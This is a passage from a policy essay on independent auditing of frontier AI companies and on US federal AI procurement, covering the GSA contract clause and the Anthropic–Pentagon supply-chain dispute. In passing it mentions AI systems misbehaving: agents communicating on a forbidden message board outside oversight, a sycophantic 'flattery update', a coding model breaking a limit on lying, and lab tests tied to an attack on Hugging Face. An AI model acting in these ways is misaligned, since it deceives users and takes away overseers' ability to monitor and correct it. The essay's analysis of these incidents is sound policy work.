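The allegations are serious, but they come from an anonymous accuser with a grievance and do not establish that Delve or the auditors committed fraud. But Delve's reply doesn't fully remove the concern about incentives. When a company that sells fast certification also refers customers to auditors, an auditor that often finds problems may get fewer referrals. The customer may not complain about a superficial audit either, because it needs the certificate to win business. A superficial audit is most likely to hurt the customer's own users, who trusted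 the certificate and had no say in choosing the auditor.

The Delve dispute concerns ordinary security and privacy rules, which are far better established than standards for frontier AI safety. If buyers find it hard to recognize a sham audit under those rules, they will find it harder in frontier AI safety, where auditors are still deciding what to test.

### Changing who chooses and pays

The risk of losing its reputation does not always keep an auditor careful. Defenders of ordinary private auditing argue that an auditor with many clients could lose all of them by covering up for one. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after fraud came to light at Enron, an energy company whose accounts it had approved. But Andersen had the same reason to be careful before the scandal and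 still approved Enron's accounts. An auditor's reputation also suffers only if someone discovers its mistakes. Financial fraud often ends in a public bankruptcy, whereas a company that skips tests for a rare catastrophe may go for years without an incident.

Paying auditors from a pooled fund would make them less likely to lose income over a harsh report. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a policy framework Anthropic released in 2026 suggested that government money or pooled contributions could keep evaluators financially independent of any single developer. Anthropic deserves some credit for supporting stricter auditing of its own industry, although proposing the rules also helps it shape them.

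Large developers already pay fees under Illinois's act to cover the state's cost of administering it. The legislature could add auditors' pay to those costs and have the state assign the auditors. That would be closer to the Indian experiment than the present arrangement is. However, developers might object to paying for auditors they did not choose, and if the state chose badly, every developer would have the same weak auditor.

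Somebody would still need to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an independent "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They also want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Large customers could increase demand for audits by making them a condition of purchase, but that alone would not improve the audits, because a vendor that needs a certificate to win a contract has another reason to choose a lenient auditor.

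### Costs and the supply of auditors

Audits could burden small companies more than large ones, because much of the cost doesn't depend on sales. In the lemons example, an audit that costs $2 million adds $2 to each sale for a company with a million sales, but $20 for a company with 100,000. If half the careless sellers pass the audit, a careful seller can afford only about $13 per sale, so the smaller company would leave the market however careful it was. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* summarizes a letter in which the Business Software Alliance brought up the cost of audits and the immaturity of the field.

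This objection has little force against the Illinois act, because the act exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Even a $5 million audit would cost a company at that threshold 1% of its revenue. The objection would be stronger if large customers demanded the same audits from every vendor, including small firms that build products on other companies' models.

Small audit firms may face a similar problem in California. State officials estimated that a July 2025 version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. The final law may cost less, and the legislature could subsidize it, but high fees would discourage the new auditors that the field needs.

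The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. They have an interest in avoiding audits, but supporters of auditing also say the field must grow quickly. Many of the people with the expertise to audit work at the companies that need auditing, so a strict ban on auditing a recent employer makes auditors more independent but leaves fewer qualified people. Even the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on a team of three.

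A shortage of auditors doesn't mean governments should wait to require audits, since few firms will train specialists for work that nobody has to buy. Illinois gives developers and auditors about 18 months after the act's signing to prepare for the first audits. This is a reasonable compromise, though the first reports may be thin. Starting with AAL-1 audits and raising the standard later would be more realistic than demanding a level of assurance that no auditor can yet provide.

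### Box-ticking and secrecy

An auditor with little time may check whether a document exists instead of whether it is any good. The Illinois act increases this risk because the audit it requires mainly covers whether a company has followed its own framework. An auditor can more easily pass a company that promises to "consider" a risk than one that promises to keep a test score below 50%, so audits could encourage companies to make vaguer promises. The act does also require an assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. A good auditor could use that assessment to ask why OpenAI's executives answered a warning about monitoring with a reminder of the release schedule, though a poor one could just confirm that the company had appointed a head of safety.

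The audit would be more useful if the auditor also had to judge whether the framework was adequate. That would require agreed standards and give auditors considerable power over companies' decisions. Anthropic has proposed a partial version, in which evaluators would publish a review of each company's risk report, including any disagreement about the overall level of risk. The draft federal bill would have auditors assess whether a developer's framework is adequate.

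The security reasons for keeping some information from the public also apply to audits, since an auditor's laptop containing trade secrets would attract thieves. Other industries manage similar risks by letting auditors read sensitive records on site under strict confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive material with only part of the audit team, or using AI to summarize records that are too risky to hand over.

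The Illinois act allows these protections, but it gives the developer a lot of control over them. An auditor who may not take notes will find it harder to compare hundreds of test results or defend a critical conclusion later. The developer also decides what to redact from the public report, though it must keep the full version and, as far as security allows, describe and justify each redaction. Even the state's access to the report is subject to the same permitted redactions. But another clause exempts from public records requests any unredacted copies the state holds, which suggests that officials may sometimes see more.

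Anthropic's proposal gives evaluators more freedom than the Illinois act. They could generally publish what they wanted, including complaints about how the company had treated them, except for confidential information such as a model's design. They would also assess whether the company's redactions were appropriate. METR and Redwood Research had some of this freedom at OpenAI. If Illinois let its auditors state whether a company's redactions affected their conclusions, readers could learn when a redaction hid something important, though not what it was.

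## How the US government buys AI, and its dispute with Anthropic

A large customer can demand audits without waiting for a law, by refusing to buy from any vendor that has not had one. The US government is one of the largest customers, and it can put the same terms into contracts with many suppliers at once. In 2026 it used this power mainly to protect its data and to discourage political bias in AI systems. For a few months it also proposed using this power against vendors' own safeguards.

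### What vendors must hand over

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must answer factual questions truthfully, and it must be politically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies' spending, explained how to apply the order in a memorandum of December 11, 2025. An agency must obtain at least four things from a vendor:

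- its acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may and may not do with the model;
- a model card, system card or data card;
- guidance for the people who will use the product;
- a way for those people to report bad answers.

An agency can ask for more, such as details of the model's training and the results of bias tests. But the vendor writes the documents, and the memorandum does not require an independent check. xAI's late card for Grok 4 would have counted as one of these documents. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, offered Grok for $0.42 per agency in September 2025, less than three months after the chatbot praised Hitler.

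The Pentagon has already learned that self-assessment can be unreliable. It required suppliers to protect sensitive data to a set standard and largely let them assess their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls. The Pentagon has since begun to phase in independent assessments.

Lying to the government can at least be expensive for a vendor. The law firm Baker Botts noted in March 2026 that the memorandum calls compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". That wording matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a supplier that knowingly submits false claims, plus a penalty for each claim. If false claims lost the government $20 million, the vendor could owe $60 million plus those penalties, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation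 of Illinois's audit law. Employees who know about a false claim can sue on the government's behalf, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 such cases in fiscal year 2025.

However, courts do not treat a requirement as material just because it is labeled "material". Baker Botts cites a case in which a supplier's breach did not count as material because the government knew about it and kept buying. The memorandum also focuses on truthfulness and neutrality, not on tests for dangerous abilities. A vendor that skipped a test for biological weapons risk would probably be safe from such a lawsuit unless it had told the government that it ran the test.

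### Three versions of a contract clause

GSA turned the policy into contract language in 2026. It published a nine-page draft of the clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on March 6 as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). In June it published a revision, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), and asked for comments by August 3. The final version took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that GSA issued the clause as a "deviation" from its regulations, which makes it binding policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

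*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two versions of the clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, covers the final version.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The government buys AI, or a contractor uses AI to do the work | An LLM processes government data, with exceptions such as word processors | The government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles its data |
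| Other companies' AI | The contractor answers for every provider's compliance | Separate duties for four kinds of provider | "Best efforts" to vet subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must "maximize" their use of US-controlled models | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules down to fully open models, but must for models that publish only their weights |
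| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Contractors must ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the AI after a termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays up to a preset share of the contract's value | Contractor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

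The duty to check other companies' AI changed the most. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its AI through a standard online agreement. Under the March draft, that company would have been responsible for the AI developer's compliance with the whole clause, even though it couldn't inspect the developer or negotiate with it.

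The contractor must now use its best efforts to investigate subcontractors before choosing them and to oversee them afterward. It can prove this with contract terms, records of its inquiries and the subcontractors' written assurances. This is fairer to the 200-person company, but a small firm's best efforts may consist of reading a system card and filing a signed form, which repeats the memorandum's weakness one step further down the supply chain.

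The final clause gives a contractor 72 hours to tell the government about a material violation of the clause. Most of the clause concerns data, so a typical violation might be training a model on an agency's prompts. The contractor also has seven days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful.

The second deadline is closer to what safety work requires. A vendor that moved an agency to a much less honest model, such as the coding model that broke xAI's limit on lying, would have to report the change within a week. But if a fault spreads quickly, the agency could receive the notice after the danger has passed. OpenAI, for example, began to withdraw its flattery update four days after it started rolling it out. Neither deadline seems to cover accidents in a vendor's own laboratory, such as the tests that led to the attack on Hugging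 Face.

The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those an employee accepts by clicking a button. This sensibly protects the government when an official agrees to terms without reading them. This precedence threatens safety work only if the clause gives agencies a right to use the model in ways the vendor's safeguards prevent, as the first draft did.

### Whether vendors may keep their own safeguards

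In March the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed that agencies could use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the proposal, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. So the ban would have applied to filters, standing instructions and restrictions on use, which are the safeguards a vendor can change most easily, but not to refusals trained into the model.

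Baker Botts noticed that the clause's ban on refusals conflicted with its requirement for truthful answers, since vendors often make a model refuse in areas where it is unreliable. Suppose a vendor blocks questions about drug doses because its model gets one in ten wrong. Removing the block would comply with the ban but give a military hospital more wrong answers.

Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft dropped both provisions and limited the government's license to the purposes of the contract and to features the vendor sells commercially. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also describes substantial revisions after industry objected. However, another law firm, Jones Walker, told clients that paragraph (b) still barred refusals. Pullin and colleagues are more convincing because they compare the drafts provision by provision and cite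 paragraph (b) of the June version as the source of a definition.

Will's detailed account of the final text mentions no ban on refusals. Vendors must also report weaker guardrails, which implies that they have guardrails in the first place. So vendors can apparently keep their ordinary safeguards, though the clause does not clearly guarantee this. An agency can still negotiate broader rights of use in a particular contract, and the government can suspend a model at any time. If an order covers work that a vendor's policy forbids, the vendor would be wise to settle the conflict before signing, because it could lose a dispute over whose terms take precedence.

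GSA also kept the right to test models for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will for *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that she did not know exactly what the last phrase meant. A vendor could reasonably worry that an official would count a refusal as ideological.

### From two assurances to a blacklist

The March draft appeared while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over the same wording. Anthropic was supplying Claude to the Pentagon and wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon would not accept restrictions beyond those in law. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes an ultimatum in which the Pentagon demanded use of Claude for "all lawful purposes".

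Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, and in late February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. GSA removed the company from its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. In the first week of March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of military contracts, including contracts held by other suppliers. Baker Botts writes that no American company had received this designation before, and that GSA's draft clause turned the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every AI vendor.

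Anthropic went to court on March 9. The government had used two different laws, and the cases reached different courts:

- In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

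The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The rulings reach opposite conclusions, but neither cancels the other because each concerns a separate designation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

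Meanwhile, other parts of the government were buying more from Anthropic. On October 27 GSA announced a 40% discount on Claude for federal agencies, with no minimum purchase. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the company's relations with civilian officials as apparently solid. Anthropic reported in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year and that weekly users of its government product were up about eightfold since February. It also put the government's savings from the discounts at an estimated $1 billion. If all of those savings come from the 40% discount, agencies would spend about $1.5 billion on products with a list price of $2.5 billion.

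One department of the US government therefore treats Anthropic as a security risk while others treat it as a bargain. The government could defend this difference on the grounds that a model could be safe enough for processing benefit claims but not for planning an attack. That defense is weaker if the danger lies in the company itself, because civilian agencies also hold sensitive data.

### Who should decide what counts as acceptable use

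The government argues that elected officials, Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a private company should not add its own rules. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work in an emergency. If each vendor set its own conditions, officers would have to remember which model refuses which task, and a vendor could gain leverage by threatening to withdraw its product during a war. The Pentagon also said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, so on this view Anthropic was asking for a veto over things that would not happen.

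Anthropic can answer that the Pentagon would have given up little by ruling out things it was not going to do. In a statement on February 26, Amodei gave two different reasons for the restrictions. The first was that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, so using them that way would endanger soldiers and civilians. The second was that the law has not caught up with surveillance by AI. An agency can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and a model could combine millions of them into profiles that no team of analysts would have time to compile.

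The first reason is a judgment about safety, like an engineer's refusal to certify a bridge for heavy trucks. If Anthropic's own staff judge that Claude would choose the wrong targets too often, selling it for targeting to keep a contract would come close to cutting corners. Better models could remove this objection. The second reason is a moral and political judgment about what the government should do, so the Pentagon's complaint about an unelected company has more force against it. This reason does not depend on how well the model works, and a more capable model makes the problem worse.

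Allowing an unsafe use is also harder to correct than refusing a safe one. If a vendor restricts too much, the Pentagon can buy from someone else, as it did when OpenAI agreed to supply it within hours of Anthropic's refusal. But if the government uses an unreliable model in a weapon, people who had no say in the contract may die. This is a reason to let a vendor decline a use, provided that it does so openly and before the government depends on the product, but it doesn't entitle the vendor to a contract.

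The strongest criticism of the government is that its penalty went too far. It could have ended the contract and chosen a vendor with fewer conditions, but the designation also restricted the use of Claude in other companies' work for the Pentagon. Congress wrote supply-chain law mainly with saboteurs and foreign adversaries in mind, and an open disagreement about contract terms is very different from sabotage. The appeals court's reasoning also has no obvious limit, because every company that updates an AI model can influence it, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. One difference is that Anthropic had announced what it would refuse.

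### What other suppliers learn

Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. That would be a loss even for people who think Anthropic was wrong. Outsiders know about the two restrictions because the company defended them in public. If a vendor gives in privately, customers, journalists and its own future employees have no record to judge.

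A vendor could also decide to avoid firm restrictions from the start. Suppose it expects $300 million in profit from military contracts and thinks a clear limit on use carries a 20% chance of losing them. The limit then has an expected cost of $60 million, while a vague policy that the vendor can reinterpret later costs almost nothing. The reaction to xAI's numerical limit on lying gave vendors a similar reason to avoid precise promises.

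If this continued for years, careful vendors might leave the market, as in Akerlof's theory. In that theory they leave because buyers can't tell which vendors are careful, whereas the Pentagon knew about Anthropic's restrictions and objected to them. Giving such a buyer better information would not help a careful vendor.

Some evidence points to a less bleak reading. Anthropic's civilian government business grew during the dispute, and the company gained some consumers because of it. GSA removed its ban on refusals within about three months, after vendors and their lawyers objected. A firm with many other customers can survive a dispute with one department, but a start-up that sells mainly to the military could not, so the pressure to drop restrictions probably falls hardest on smaller, specialized suppliers.

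The dispute also offers only limited evidence on whether the government punishes safety work, because it was about how a customer may use a model, not how long a vendor tests it. Neither side's rules would have stopped Anthropic from running more evaluations. But the dispute sets a worrying precedent for safety staff that a vendor's judgment about its product's limits can count as a threat.

### Buying in a way that rewards care

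Agencies could instead use their contracts to make careful work profitable. Vendors in GSA's published deals now compete mostly on price. Wilkinson reports that Google was offering Gemini for $0.47 per agency until mid-November, and that agencies had come to depend on promotional prices. A vendor with rich investors can sell at a loss, whatever its safety record.

Suppose an agency gives each bid a score for price and a score for safety. The lowest price gets 100 points, and a higher one gets proportionally fewer. A careful vendor bids $10 million and earns 90 points for safety. A careless one bids $8 million and earns 40. The careful vendor gets 80 points for price, so if safety makes up a share *w* of the total, the scores are

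careful: 80(1 − *w*) + 90*w*; careless: 100(1 − *w*) + 40*w*.

| Weight on safety | Careful vendor | Careless vendor | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 100 | Careless |
| 20% | 82 | 88 | Careless |
| 30% | 83 | 82 | Careful |
| 40% | 84 | 76 | Careful |

The careful vendor wins once safety counts for more than about 29% of the score. A weight of 5% or 10% would add paperwork without changing the winner. Self-assessment would defeat the scheme, because if the careless vendor could describe itself well enough to also score 90 on safety, it would win at every weight below 100%.

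Agencies could get an independent check by buying only from companies that undergo the audits Brundage and colleagues recommend. They could start by requiring AAL-1, then move the leading companies to AAL-2. GSA could choose the auditors and pay them from a fee on all AI contracts. It already writes the contracts, so collecting the fee would not require a new organization.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, recommends that federal agencies also favor interpretable AI when they buy, especially for high-stakes uses (*Accelerating AI Interpretability to Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, 2025). Interpretable systems are ones whose inner workings people can examine and understand. Favoring them would reward research as well as testing. But current methods explain only part of what a large model does, so a strict requirement could leave agencies with nothing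 to buy. Giving interpretable systems extra points when scoring bids would be more realistic.

Vendors should have to report incidents even when no government data is involved. A useful rule would require any vendor that sells a model to an agency to report a serious loss of control over that model, or a closely related one, within 72 hours, even if it happened during internal tests. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to decide after its June 27 alert whether agents using a forbidden message board were a reportable incident. The reports would need some legal protection, or vendors would follow their lawyers' advice and write them cautiously.

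Insurance would cover harm to outsiders, which the present clause leaves out. The clause caps a contractor's liability for removing a failed AI system at 25% of the order, or $1 million on a $4 million order, and the money covers only the government's own costs. An agency could require proof of insurance for injuries to outsiders, from an insurer that inspects the vendor's safety work. Trout warns that insurance for catastrophes is unlikely to appear without government action, so agencies would have to begin with smaller risks or help create the insurer.

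A purchasing standard should also let vendors restrict how their products are used. Each bidder could list its restrictions in advance, and the agency could reject a bid whose restrictions did not suit the job. Both sides would then know the restrictions before soldiers or benefit offices relied on the product, and a rejected vendor would lose a sale without being treated as a security risk.

Such a standard would give officials more power over vendors, and the history of the GSA clause is a good reason for caution. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that even the softened text on accuracy leaves some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor". Officials could use a broad demand for "safe" AI in the same way. Specific duties, such as an audit at a stated level or a report within 72 hours, are harder to use for political ends.

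### Do buyers' standards change what vendors do?

Canada's rules have given its government stronger rights for some years. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that help federal officials make decisions about people, such as whether to approve an application. The department must complete an impact assessment before it uses the system, and outside experts must review higher-risk systems. When the software is proprietary, the government keeps the right to access and test it, and to let outsiders audit it. These rights go further than the documents in the US memorandum because they do not depend on the vendor's account of its own product. However, a department without skilled testers may never use them.

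Cybersecurity offers some evidence about whether purchasing rules work. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers on many contracts involving personal data to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic protections such as updating software and controlling who can log in. A company can get the ordinary certificate by answering a questionnaire that an assessor reviews, while the "Plus" version includes technical tests. The government reports that organizations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents. Some of that difference must exist because careful companies are more likely to apply, so the figure does not show how much the purchasing rule itself improved security.

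AI vendors seem to respond when a large buyer cares about something measurable. Within four months of Trump's order on neutrality, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* and Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Both companies had worked on the subject before and had other reasons to study it, so the order may only have affected the timing. But both turned a complaint about political bias into a published test score, which no law required them to do.

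The GSA clause is too new to have produced similar evidence on safety, and the government has limited leverage over the largest vendors. Baker Botts warned in March that companies with little federal revenue might stop selling to the government if the terms were too costly, which would force agencies to buy from smaller, less capable suppliers. A demanding standard would therefore work better if other large buyers adopted it too. If a bank, a hospital system and an allied government all accepted the same audit, a vendor would have more reason to pass it and would pay for it only once.
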